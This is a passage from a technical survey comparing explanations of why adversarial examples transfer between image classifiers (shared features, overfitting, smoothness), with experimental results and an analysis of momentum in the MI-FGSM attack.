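Flatness-seeking attacks also do not always transfer better. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) links transfer to the flatness of the loss around an adversarial example and the example's closeness to a local optimum of each surrogate. The Common Weakness Attack pursues both. In the benchmark, it fooled the four vision transformers 39.7% of the time on average, compared with 54.4% for the plain ensemble. It also fooled ResNet-50, one of its own surrogates, only 87.1% of the time, compared with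 99.4% for the plain ensemble, so a weaker attack on the surrogates may explain part of the shortfall.

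## Evidence that separates the explanations

Many results fit more than one explanation of transfer, so the most useful experiments are those where the explanations predict different outcomes. These experiments examine what a perturbation contains, whether it works across training methods, which wrong label it produces on a second model, and why light adversarial training makes a model a better surrogate.

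### Perturbations without class information

Ilyas and colleagues showed with their relabelled images that a perturbation towards "cat" can contain features of real cats. Nakkiran suspected that ordinary attacks pick up such features only as a by-product. For example, when PGD perturbs a photograph of a dog towards "plane", it may make the picture bluer because planes usually appear against the sky.

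Nakkiran therefore designed an attack that avoids anything other networks would respond to. Let f be the network under attack, y the true label and t the wrong label that the attacker wants. With ten more networks, f₁ to f₁₀, the attack looks for the image x′ within the budget that minimises

J(f; x′, t) + [J(f₁; x′, y) + … + J(f₁₀; x′, y)] / 10

The first term pushes f towards the wrong label, and the second keeps the other ten networks predicting the correct one. All eleven were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. Nakkiran tested the images on a newly trained ResNet-18 not used in the attack, then repeated the relabelling experiment in which each class becomes the next one on the list.

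| Attack and budget | Success on f | Same wrong label on a new network | Relabelling: true class | Relabelling: next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 per pixel value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 length 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The last two columns show how often a classifier trained on the relabelled images assigned ordinary test images to their true class or to the next class. Classifiers trained on Nakkiran's images almost never chose the true class. They had learned from the visible objects rather than the perturbations. A perturbation can therefore fool a network without containing anything useful about its target class.

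Engstrom and colleagues use their own relabelling result to answer the suspicion about by-products. They argue that if PGD added only a trace of class features, a classifier trained on the images should still have relied mainly on the visible objects, and theirs did not. Nakkiran's PGD results weaken this reply, because with the 8/255 budget the classifier gave the next class far more often than the true one, which means it relied mainly on the visible objects. PGD's perturbations clearly contain class features, but whether a classifier relies more on them than on the visible object seems to depend on the attack's settings.

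Nakkiran's result does not favour the feature view over the overfitting view. The second term of the attack removes whatever f has in common with the other ten networks, so any theory in which transfer depends on something shared would predict that transfer fails. Under the feature view, the shared part also helps to recognise ordinary images. The relabelling results support that claim, because networks learned almost nothing from the images once the shared part was gone.

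Nakkiran also constructed a task whose data contain no fragile patterns. The images are entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is 1, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images was still robust after one pass through the data. But once it had fit 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its prediction for almost any test image. Overfitting can therefore make a network vulnerable, although this experiment did not measure transfer.

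### How common are such perturbations?

Crawford and colleagues call adversarial examples that don't use features of the data "adversarial bugs". To find these bugs, they train four copies of the attacked network from different random seeds and average the copies' predictions. An example's score is how far this average moves when the perturbation is added, divided by the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes. A score of 1 means the copies respond to the perturbed image as they would to a real change of class. A score near 0 means they hardly respond, so the example exploits a flaw in one network.

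The table gives the share of successful attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 that scored below 0.10. It also covers a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method for finding weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

| Budget | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

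Bugs are therefore common only when the budget is small. With a larger budget, PGD changes features that all the copies use. Crawford and colleagues suggest that these features shape the loss throughout training, so the gradient tends to point towards them.

Simple changes to an image also undo most bugs. Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured two sets of adversarial images made with a budget of 16/255. The attacker's label survived in 95.1% of the ordinary PGD images but in only 3.9% of the images made with Nakkiran's method, 85.7% of which went back to the correct label. The loss also looked sharper around the bugs in the examples they plotted. This fits the idea that perturbations at sharp peaks of the surrogate's loss transfer badly, and may help explain why attacks that alter the image at every step transfer well.

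The score measures transfer to other networks, so it cannot show on its own that class features cause transfer. As separate evidence, Crawford and colleagues replicated Nakkiran's relabelling result. Classifiers trained on the non-transferring images scored 7.8% with the fixed new class and 11.3% with random ones, compared with 33.4% and 62.0% for ordinary PGD images.

A high score also doesn't mean that an attack will work on other architectures. I-FGSM images made on a ResNet-50 seldom fooled the other classifiers in the February 2026 benchmark, even at 16/255. The comparison is loose because that benchmark used ImageNet-style photographs, but it suggests that copies of one architecture share many weaknesses that other architectures lack.

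### Do the features depend on the training method?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a pattern can help a classifier without being a real property of the images. If someone stamps a meaningless mark on every training picture of a cat, a classifier will learn to use the mark. They argue that a real feature should be useful under many training methods, and they test this with three that do not need labels:

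- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image.
- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise.

Li and colleagues used Ilyas and colleagues' procedure to make two versions of CIFAR-10, one with robust features and one with non-robust features. They trained networks on each version with all four methods, including supervised training, and fitted a linear classifier to the outputs of the networks trained without labels. They then divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on the original images. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

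Given these ratios, non-robust features may still be useful outside supervised training. The ratio for contrastive learning was 0.433. A contrastive network in the same study classified about 78.5% of ordinary images correctly, so that ratio would mean an accuracy of roughly 34%, over three times the chance rate.

The comparison also favours robust features. Li and colleagues put no limit on changes to the robust images, so these could come to look like their new class, but they limited changes to the non-robust images to an L2 norm of 0.5. The non-robust images therefore still show the original object, and training without labels does not reward a model for using the faint pattern instead.

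The transfer test is more direct. Li and colleagues made adversarial examples on networks trained with each method, using the same cross-entropy loss. The examples transferred well between three supervised architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3) but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Training method therefore mattered more than architecture, which fits the feature view only if networks trained by different methods learn different fragile features from the same photographs.

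The attacker's choice of loss can widen the gap. In another test on CIFAR-10, attacks that used the full contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. Attacks that pushed the network's output as far as possible from its output for the original image lowered accuracy to 33.2%, and attacks on the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that the division between training methods is not absolute.

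They also question whether robust features are enough to make a model robust. A supervised network trained only on the "robust" images classified 12.4% of images correctly under a strong attack at 4/255. Crawford and colleagues reply that such a network reverts to non-robust features because the robust images still contain them. In their view, the features depend on how a network processes its input as well as on the data. Both sides therefore reject the idea that the data alone determine which features are useful to a model.

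### Classifiers with hand-designed features

If fragile patterns belong to the images, they might also mislead classifiers that use hand-designed features instead of learning their own. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* with histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which describe an image by counting edge directions in small cells. They made adversarial examples on a VGG-16 and gave the HOG descriptions of these images to four kinds of classifier. FGSM with a budget of 4/255 lowered accuracy by 16.6% to 59.1% of its original value, depending on the classifier and the HOG settings. An AlexNet, a neural network trained directly on the images, lost 14.4%.

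These drops are hard to interpret because Hsain and colleagues attacked the same images they had used to train the HOG classifiers. The table compares the results for their basic HOG setting with the accuracy on held-out images.

| HOG classifier | Training images, unaltered | Held-out images, unaltered | Training images after FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 54.3% | 26.9% | 30.4% |
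| Decision tree | 35.2% | 23.4% | 20.8% |
| Linear SVM | 42.0% | 41.3% | 27.4% |
| Kernel SVM | 74.3% | 33.4% | 31.0% |

Three of the classifiers did about as well on attacked training images as on new, unaltered ones, so FGSM may only have removed the benefit of having memorised those images. This would not explain the linear SVM's drop of about 15 percentage points, since it had memorised very little. But Hsain and colleagues report no comparison with random noise, which could also disturb the edges that HOG counts. The study is therefore weak evidence that hand-designed and learned features share weaknesses.

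FGSM did more damage than PGD in all 32 combinations of classifier and setting, although PGD was far more effective on the VGG-16 surrogate itself. Hsain and colleagues attribute this to PGD overfitting to the surrogate. As in the benchmark, FGSM's larger changes to the image may also contribute.

### Which wrong label does the second model give?

Waseda and colleagues found that when an attack transfers, the second model usually assigns the same wrong label as the first. This favours shared features over similar boundaries as the explanation, but it also fits Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that models learn similar weights.

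Two networks are less likely to make the same mistake by chance when there are more classes. Waseda and colleagues used photographs of 100 aircraft variants, for which random wrong labels would match only about 1% of the time. Untargeted attacks often produced matching wrong labels, but many variants look alike, so both networks may have confused an aircraft with its nearest relative. Targeted attacks avoid this problem because the target class is chosen at random. They produced fewer matches, but still more than expected by chance.

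Even a network and an earlier version of itself from the same training run sometimes gave different wrong labels. As the perturbations grew, matching labels became more common on CIFAR-10, but the rate of different wrong labels stayed about the same or rose.

Waseda and colleagues attribute this to differences in how networks use non-robust features, citing their results with images aimed at two wrong classes at once. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, these images made a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 give the two chosen labels more than 90% of the time. The researchers also made such images on CIFAR-10 for two ResNet-18s that had started from identical weights. New classifiers trained on these images with either set of labels reached 50.1% to 59.2% accuracy on ordinary images.

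The explanation is plausible, but differences in feature use could account for almost any pattern of agreement. It does predict that perturbations built on several networks should produce fewer cases where models choose different wrong labels. In Waseda and colleagues' test, adding a DenseNet-121 reduced that number only from 250 to 216. As a share of the images that fooled the ResNet-18, these cases rose from 5.5% to 7.2%. The gain in matching labels supports the explanation much better.

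Superposition could also produce disagreements if networks arrange their features differently. Waseda and colleagues' experiments do not rule this out, and they leave open whether something other than non-robust features causes some of the mistakes.

### Why slightly robust surrogates work better

Light adversarial training of a surrogate makes its attacks transfer better, but heavy training makes them transfer worse again. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) showed this for targeted attacks, which rarely transfer. Its surrogates were ResNet-50s trained to resist perturbations of different L2 lengths. A perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly over an image, changes each pixel value by less than 0.1 on the scale of 0 to 255. The attacks used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and the usual budget of 16/255.

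| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Surrogate trained at 0.1 | Surrogate trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with captions rather than to assign ImageNet labels. Its 0.4% fits Li and colleagues' finding that attacks transfer poorly between models trained by different methods, but the 26.7% shows that a better surrogate can partly overcome this difference.

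Springer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the features that networks share. To measure this overlap, they perturbed one photograph until the surrogate represented it like another, then compared the target's representations of the two images. With an ordinary surrogate, the average cosine similarity was 0.333 in VGG-16 and 0.066 in ViT. These values rose to 0.528 and 0.195 with a surrogate adversarially trained at 0.1, but were only 0.333 and 0.086 with one trained at 5. The researchers infer that ordinary networks share fewer features than people had assumed, while a slightly robust network relies on features that all the targets use. With too much adversarial training, the surrogate does not use fragile features that ordinary targets depend on.

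Awad and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates on a wider range of targets, using untargeted attacks with a budget of 16/255. They trained the adversarially trained surrogates with a budget of 2/255 per pixel value, which is small by the usual standard but allows changes about 30 times as large in L2 norm as Springer and colleagues' budget of 0.1. The table gives the targets' average accuracy under attack. The figures in brackets show the approximate share of correctly classified images that the attack caused the targets to misclassify, calculated from their average accuracy on unaltered images and assuming that images misclassified before the attack remain misclassified.

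| Surrogates | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% (58%) | 48.09% (25%) |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% (66%) | 13.16% (80%) |

Robust surrogates had a modest advantage against ordinary targets and a very large one against robust targets. Shared robust features would predict this difference, but smoothness alone would not obviously do so. Awad and colleagues also support the feature explanation with maps of the pixels that influence a prediction, though a few such maps are only suggestive. For a picture of an ostrich, the robust network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary network relied on feather texture and background.

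The results for individual pairs are more informative. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced an ordinary DenseNet-201's accuracy to 8.45%, compared with 11.95% for examples made on a robust DenseNet-121. The ordinary surrogate was also better within the EfficientNet family (14.35% versus 22.90%) and between two vision transformers (33.90% versus 39.45%). Closely related architectures seem to share fragile details that adversarial training removes.

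In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) offer a rival explanation based on the surrogate's smoothness and the similarity of its gradients to the target's. They measure smoothness by how quickly the input gradient can change near an image. As they increased the adversarial training budget, surrogates became steadily smoother, but their gradients became less similar to the targets'. Transfer rose while the gain in smoothness outweighed the loss of similarity, then fell. They propose that similarity declines because adversarial examples lie away from the natural images on which the targets were trained.

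Other ways of altering the training data should then reduce gradient similarity as well. Zhang and colleagues tested four, including methods that blend two images or cut pieces out of them, and all four reduced similarity and produced worse surrogates. The alterations that gave the most accurate surrogates also gave the adversarial examples that transferred worst, which counts against the idea that a model with more useful features must be a better surrogate.

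Results with SAM show that a surrogate can improve without learning more robust features. Zhang and colleagues found that SAM improves surrogates and keeps their gradients similar to the targets', but Crawford and colleagues found that it does not make a network's features more robust. On CIFAR-10, the average perturbation needed to change those features was 0.013 per pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 1, with or without SAM, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

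Adversarial examples transfer better from surrogates whose training stops early. *Going Further* (2023) challenges earlier researchers' feature explanation, which attributed this to a changing balance between robust and non-robust features during training. In its experiments, early stopping improved transfer from surrogates trained on either kind of feature, and to targets trained on either kind. This is easier to explain by a general property of the surrogate, such as a flatter loss.

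The overfitting view explains why light adversarial training helps transfer, but not why heavy training hurts it, unless we also assume that heavy training makes the surrogate less similar to the target. The feature view predicts that transfer peaks with light training and that robust surrogates work especially well against robust targets, but it explains the effects of SAM and early stopping less well. The superposition view makes no clear prediction about where transfer peaks, although Gorton and Lewis linked adversarial training to less superposition.

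### Compatible claims and a deciding experiment

The explanations differ largely in emphasis. A perturbation carries over to another model when the two models' gradients align, and shared fragile features are one reason they align. An attack can still overfit by using parts of the surrogate's gradient that other models lack, and Nakkiran's images are the extreme case of this. These explanations can all hold even if some adversarial examples contain no class features and some training methods learn different features from others.

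It remains unclear whether light adversarial training helps mainly by smoothing the surrogate or by changing its features. Researchers could test this with two equally smooth surrogates, one made with light adversarial training and the other with SAM or a penalty on the input gradient. They would use both to attack targets trained on mostly robust features and targets trained on mostly non-robust ones, after checking that the two sets of training images do differ in this respect. If smoothness matters more, the two surrogates should perform about as well as each other against each group of targets. If features matter more, the adversarially trained surrogate should have an advantage against the targets trained on robust features but not against the others.

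Testing the superposition explanation would require networks that learn the same features from the same photographs but arrange those features differently. Stevinson and colleagues' account predicts that attacks will transfer less well between such networks, while Ilyas and colleagues' account gives no reason to expect a drop.

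## Momentum in iterative attacks

At each step, I-FGSM uses only the gradient at the current image. In 2017, Dong and colleagues added momentum, a standard technique for training neural networks, so that each step also uses the earlier gradients. Their attack, MI-FGSM, fooled other models about twice as often as I-FGSM did, though it is less clear why momentum helps. Many newer attacks build on MI-FGSM.

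### Momentum as inertia

Ordinary training moves a network's weights θ against the gradient g of the loss. With momentum, the weights follow a running sum m of past gradients:

mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + gₜ

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · mₜ

Here η is the learning rate, and β, usually a little below 1, controls how slowly the influence of past gradients fades. If the gradient stays at 1 and β is 0.9, m grows from 1 to 1.9 to 2.71 and approaches 10, so the steps get longer while the direction stays the same. If the gradient then drops to zero, m shrinks by only 10% per step and the weights keep moving.

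Momentum is also called the heavy-ball method because the updates behave like a heavy ball rolling over a landscape. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Inertia*, write momentum as an equation of motion in which the gradient supplies the force and the friction is proportional to 1 − β. A β closer to 1 means less friction, so the ball keeps its earlier direction for longer, a tendency called inertia.

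### The MI-FGSM update

MI-FGSM starts from the original image x with an empty running sum, g₀ = 0, and a step size of α = ε/T for T steps. Each step has two lines:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The first line divides the current gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and adds the result to μ times the previous running sum. The second line moves every pixel value by α in the direction given by the sign of the new running sum.

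Dong and colleagues normalise the gradient because its size varied greatly from step to step. With cross-entropy loss, for example, if the network gives the true label a probability p, the loss changes at a rate of 1 − p as the network's raw score for that label changes. That rate is 0.01 when p is 0.99, and 0.99 when the attack has pushed p down to 0.01. Without normalisation, the later gradients could be about a hundred times as large as the first ones and would dominate the sum. I-FGSM doesn't have this problem because it takes the sign of each gradient separately. Dong and colleagues use the L1 norm but note that other norms would work too.

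The decay factor μ gives a normalised gradient from k steps ago μᵏ times the weight of the current one. With μ = 0, only the current gradient counts and the attack is I-FGSM. With μ = 1, all the gradients so far count equally. Above 1, older gradients count more than newer ones, and if μ is very large, the first gradient determines the direction of every step. The attack then takes T steps of ε/T in the same direction, which gives the same image as FGSM. MI-FGSM therefore ranges from I-FGSM to FGSM as μ increases.

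The sign step also removes the acceleration of ordinary momentum, in which steps grow longer when successive gradients agree. MI-FGSM uses only the sign of the accumulated gradient, so momentum can change the direction of a pixel's next step but not its length.

### Two pixels over three steps

Suppose an image has two pixels, the step size is 1.6, and the normalised gradients in three successive steps are those in the second column.

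| Step | Normalised gradient | Running sum with μ = 1 | Running sum with μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| 2 | (0.7, −0.3) | (1.3, 0.1) | (1.0, −0.1) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.4) | (1.9, 0.5) | (1.1, 0.35) |

The first pixel rises at every step and ends 4.8 higher in every version of the attack. The second pixel's change depends on μ. Without momentum, it goes up, down and up again, and ends 1.6 higher. With μ = 1, its accumulated gradient stays positive at the second step, so it rises three times and ends 4.8 higher. With μ = 0.5, the earlier gradient contributes only 0.2, which is too small to offset the new −0.3, so the pixel still goes down at the second step and ends 1.6 higher, as it did without momentum.

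More generally, when μ is at or below 0.5, momentum can change a pixel's step only if its normalised gradients differ in size. If they are all the same size, the newest one always outweighs all the earlier ones together. For simplicity, the example gives every version the same gradients. In a real attack, the versions would have different images after the second step, and therefore different gradients.

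### Results from 2017 to 2026

Dong and colleagues made adversarial examples with ten steps, a budget of 16 and μ = 1. The targets had a clean error of zero on the images used. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the success rates on three undefended targets were:

| Attack | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| I-FGSM | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
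| MI-FGSM | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both fooled the surrogate, Inception-v3, 100% of the time, so momentum improved transfer without lowering the success rate on the surrogate. Dong and colleagues used each of four networks in turn as the surrogate for the other three. MI-FGSM's success rate was at least double I-FGSM's in ten of the twelve surrogate-target pairs.

Momentum also helped when the attack used several surrogates. With three networks as surrogates and the fourth as the target, I-FGSM succeeded 43.5% to 72.1% of the time, depending on the target, and MI-FGSM succeeded 69.6% to 87.9% of the time. I-FGSM beat FGSM on all four targets, although it usually does worse than FGSM with a single surrogate. This difference fits the overfitting view.

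Dong and colleagues tested targeted attacks using six surrogate models and a perturbation budget of 48, three times the usual one. MI-FGSM made undefended target models output the chosen label 11.4% to 17.6% of the time, compared with 3.3% to 9.0% for I-FGSM.

The team won both the untargeted and targeted attack contests at the NIPS 2017 competition. The organisers supplied 5,000 images, set perturbation budgets between 4 and 16, and tested every attack against every submitted defence. The winning untargeted entry used ten steps of MI-FGSM with μ = 1 on eight surrogates at once, and the targeted entry used two or five surrogates, depending on the budget. Both entries combined momentum with ensembles, so the wins cannot show how much momentum contributed.

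By 2026, MI-FGSM had become a baseline. The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses it as the default basis for attacks that alter the image, the loss or the surrogate, so momentum contributes to most of those results too. On its own, MI-FGSM had an average success rate of 34.3% on the seven undefended targets, ranging from 57.9% on VGG-16 to 14.5% on ViT. It still beat I-FGSM by about 15 percentage points, but it beat FGSM by only about 6. In 2017, its lead over FGSM was more than 20 points for transfer between Inception-v3 and Inception-v4. The two studies used different networks, so the smaller lead does not mean the attack has become weaker.

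### Decay factor and number of steps

To choose μ, Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Success on each of the other three networks peaked near μ = 1 and then fell. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Yao and Wang, 2024) repeated the test on attacks with momentum, using VGG-16 as the surrogate and 10,000 ImageNet images, and found the best values at 1.0 and 1.2. Such high values would be a strange choice in ordinary training, where β = 1 means that momentum never decays and the weights may never settle, but an attack of ten fixed-length steps doesn't need to settle.

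The difference between the two attacks is clearer when the number of steps changes. With a single step, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM are identical to FGSM. As Dong and colleagues increased the number from one to ten, I-FGSM's success on other models gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. Zhang, Yao and Wang tested up to 20 steps. The attacks with momentum improved at first, but the best number of steps varied, and one attack peaked at five.

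Much of momentum's usual advantage over I-FGSM comes from running I-FGSM with settings that suit it poorly. In the same study, I-FGSM averaged 36.1% and MI-FGSM 55.6% with the usual ten steps and a step size of 1.6. When Zhang, Yao and Wang chose the best settings for each attack, the averages were 51.6% and 56.7%.

### Are steadier directions the reason?

According to Dong and colleagues, momentum succeeds because it steadies the attack's direction and helps the attack escape poor local maxima, which are peaks in the surrogate's loss that other models do not share.

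"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" tested how steady the updates were by measuring the cosine similarity between successive perturbations, averaged over 1,000 images. The similarity was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM, but MI-FGSM would produce some of this increase even with unrelated gradients, because it sums them. Suppose ten successive gradients are unrelated and equally long. The sums after nine and ten steps share nine gradients, so the cosine between them is √0.9, or about 0.95. After taking signs, the cosine is still about 0.8 if the entries follow a normal distribution. For I-FGSM, it would be zero. The measurement shows that momentum steadies the updates, but not that steadier updates transfer better.

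A stronger test is to steady the direction without momentum. Wang, Yan and Wei (2022), in *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Spatial Momentum*, computed gradients on twelve randomly padded and resized copies of the image at each step and averaged them. Even without a running sum, these averages changed less from step to step than I-FGSM's gradients. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the attack fooled Inception-ResNet-v2 53.8% of the time, compared with 21.9% for I-FGSM and 47.9% for MI-FGSM. Adding momentum made the direction steadier still and raised the rate to 76.1%. These results support the first explanation, but not conclusively, because altering the image can improve transfer by itself and the attack uses twelve gradients per step instead of one.

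Steadier directions also make the perturbation larger, because fewer of a pixel's steps cancel out. Dong and colleagues mention this as another possible reason for better transfer but do not test it. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) reports average pixel changes between 10 and 11, out of a maximum of 16, for MI-FGSM and four other attacks with momentum. Ten steps of 1.6 in random directions would give an average of only about 4.

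Perturbation size cannot fully explain how well an attack transfers. FGSM moves almost every pixel value by the full 16, yet MI-FGSM transferred much better in 2017 with smaller changes. Size could still explain part of MI-FGSM's lead over I-FGSM. Zhang, Yao and Wang found that several attacks with momentum improved with steps slightly longer than ε/T, which also let a perturbation use more of its budget.

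Even with momentum, the step directions are not completely steady. Zhu and colleagues report that more than half of the signs were still changing at the end of the attack. The rate over the whole attack must have been lower, because a pixel must take about eight of its ten steps in one direction to end 10 away from its starting value. The other two steps allow at most about four sign changes across the nine pairs of successive steps, or roughly 44%, which is still high for an attack with μ = 1.

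### Does momentum escape poor maxima?

Dong and colleagues' second explanation relies on earlier plots by Liu and colleagues, which show small isolated regions where one model gives a wrong label and others do not. Dong and colleagues argue that I-FGSM gets trapped in such regions and that momentum moves the attack out of them. They did not measure how often either attack enters or leaves these regions. Their indirect evidence is that I-FGSM transfers worse with more steps and MI-FGSM does not.

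The earlier two-peak example shows how momentum could help an attack escape a sharp peak. The surrogate's loss has a sharp peak at x = 2 and a flat one at x = 6, and between them it follows whichever curve is higher. Starting at x = 0.2 with steps of 0.5, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both reach 2.2 after four steps, just past the sharp peak, where the gradient points back towards it. I-FGSM follows the gradient back to 1.7 and then alternates between 1.7 and 2.2. MI-FGSM with μ = 1 follows the sum of all the normalised gradients so far. With only one pixel, each of these is +1 or −1, so the sum at 2.2 is 4 − 1 = 3. This is still positive, so MI-FGSM moves on to 2.7, where the loss rises towards the flat peak.

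Normalisation limits the effect of the sharp peak's steep far side, whose gradient counts only as −1, and the peak is so narrow that the attack crosses it in one step. But the attack would also overshoot the flat peak. When it passes x = 6, the sum has reached 10, and the attack continues for nine more steps before the sum returns to zero. Momentum therefore helps in this example only if the attack stops before it moves too far past the flat peak.

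Tao, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Step-size*, question whether known results about ordinary momentum apply to MI-FGSM. The sign step and normalisation change the method so much that it is unclear whether it still converges faster or avoids local maxima. They also found that a higher loss on the surrogate does not guarantee better transfer. One of their attacks, AdaMI-FGM, raised the surrogate's loss faster than MI-FGSM but transferred to undefended models only about as well. A "poor" maximum therefore cannot be defined only by its low loss on the surrogate.

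Momentum may lead attacks to flatter maxima, which the overfitting view associates with better transfer, but a result about ordinary training counts against this. Xie and colleagues proved that momentum helps the weights move past saddle points, where the loss is level but at neither a maximum nor a minimum, and that it hardly affects whether training ends in a flat or a sharp minimum, provided the learning rate is adjusted to match. Their proof depends on the random noise from training on small batches of data. An attack on a single image has no such noise, so the result may not carry over.

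The other result comes from attacks to which Ge and colleagues added a penalty for steep slopes. The average success rate on seven other models rose by 5.3 percentage points for I-FGSM and by 7.2 for MI-FGSM. If momentum already led to flat maxima, the penalty should have helped MI-FGSM less than I-FGSM. But as noted earlier, the gains may not come from the penalty alone.

### A vote over past gradients

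With μ = 1, momentum is the sum of all the gradients so far, each divided by its L1 norm, and the sign of that sum determines whether a pixel's value rises or falls. One large gradient can therefore outweigh several small ones. If a pixel's normalised gradients are 0.1, 0.1 and −0.3, the sum is −0.1 and the pixel moves down, although two of the three gradients pointed up. The longer a pixel has moved in one direction, the more opposing gradients it takes to reverse it.

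If momentum works by pooling gradients, it should help to collect some before the first step. Zhang, Yao and Wang tested this by starting the momentum sum with gradients from five random points near the original image, which raised MI-FGSM's average success rate from 55.6% to 64.4%. Using gradients from five preliminary steps of MI-FGSM instead raised it to only 60.7%. Gradients from around the image seem more useful than gradients from a single path, though both versions needed extra computation.

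Momentum also improves transfer without the sign. Dong and colleagues tested a version for L2 budgets that takes a step of fixed length along the running sum of gradients instead of using its signs. When examples made on Inception-v3 were used to attack Inception-v4, momentum raised the success rate from 39.9% to 67.6%. Neither this version nor MI-FGSM can take longer steps when successive gradients agree, but both combine the directions of many gradients.

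HBI-FGSM, the heavy-ball version by Tao, Bao and colleagues, takes the sign of the current gradient alone and then adds momentum as a fraction of the previous movement. It fooled Inception-v4 32.3% of the time, compared with 21.2% for I-FGSM and 44.0% for MI-FGSM in the same tests. These results don't fairly test whether combining gradients works better than carrying on the movement, because the fraction was only 0.07. A pixel that had been rising by about 1.7 per step would still fall by about 1.5 as soon as its gradient changed sign.

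Another attack from the same study, AdaI-FGM, is harder to reconcile with both of Dong and colleagues' explanations. It has no momentum. It multiplies each pixel's current gradient by α and divides it by the square root of the sum of that pixel's squared gradients so far. Squaring removes the signs, so past gradients affect only the size of a pixel's step, and the step changes direction whenever the gradient changes sign. Even so, AdaI-FGM fooled Inception-v4 45.7% of the time, slightly more often than MI-FGSM.

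The length of the steps may explain this. AdaI-FGM's first step changes each pixel value by the full α, and later steps become shorter if the gradients stay about the same size. The gradient at the original image therefore has the most influence. Tao, Bao and colleagues also chose α from seven values for this attack but fixed it at ε/T for I-FGSM. Together with I-FGSM's results at its best settings, this suggests that an attack can gain much of momentum's benefit by relying more on gradients near the original image.

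### Less dependence on the surrogate's curvature

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) contains a proof that points in a similar direction. It concerns interactions between pixels, meaning how much more two pixel changes achieve together than separately. The proof covers a simplified attack that moves along the average of all gradients so far, without normalisation or a sign step. For small perturbations, step t of this attack is approximately

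α · [ g + α · ((t − 1)/2) · Hg ]

where g is the gradient at the original image and H is the matrix of second derivatives there, which records how a change to one pixel alters the gradient at another. The same calculation without momentum gives t − 1 in place of (t − 1)/2. Averaging therefore halves the influence of H, and the proof concludes that the perturbed pixels interact less.

The average depends less on the curvature H of the surrogate's loss along the path than later gradients do, because it still includes the early gradients, which depend on H much less. Since two models can have similar gradients at an image but different curvature around it, this weaker dependence could plausibly improve transfer. The proof does not cover MI-FGSM itself, because taking signs discards the step lengths used in the calculation.

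### Adaptive inertia

"Inertia" is also part of the name of a method for training networks. In Adaptive Inertia, or Adai, Xie and colleagues give each weight its own value of β instead of using one for the whole network:

βᵢ = 1 − β₀ · vᵢ / v̄

Here vᵢ is a running average of the squared gradient for weight i, v̄ is the mean of these averages across all weights, and β₀ is a constant. Negative values of β become 0. With β₀ = 0.1, a weight whose vᵢ equals v̄ has a β of 0.9, one whose vᵢ is twice v̄ has 0.8, and one whose vᵢ is a tenth of v̄ has 0.99. Weights with small gradients therefore have the most inertia, which helps them cross nearly flat regions. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, networks trained this way did better on new data than those trained with the usual methods.

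In an attack, the same rule would give each pixel its own decay factor, and pixels with small gradients would keep their direction longest. Despite its similar name, AdaI-FGM instead adapts the length of each pixel's steps. Its "I" stands for "iterative", as in I-FGSM.

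## How much of the gain comes from momentum itself

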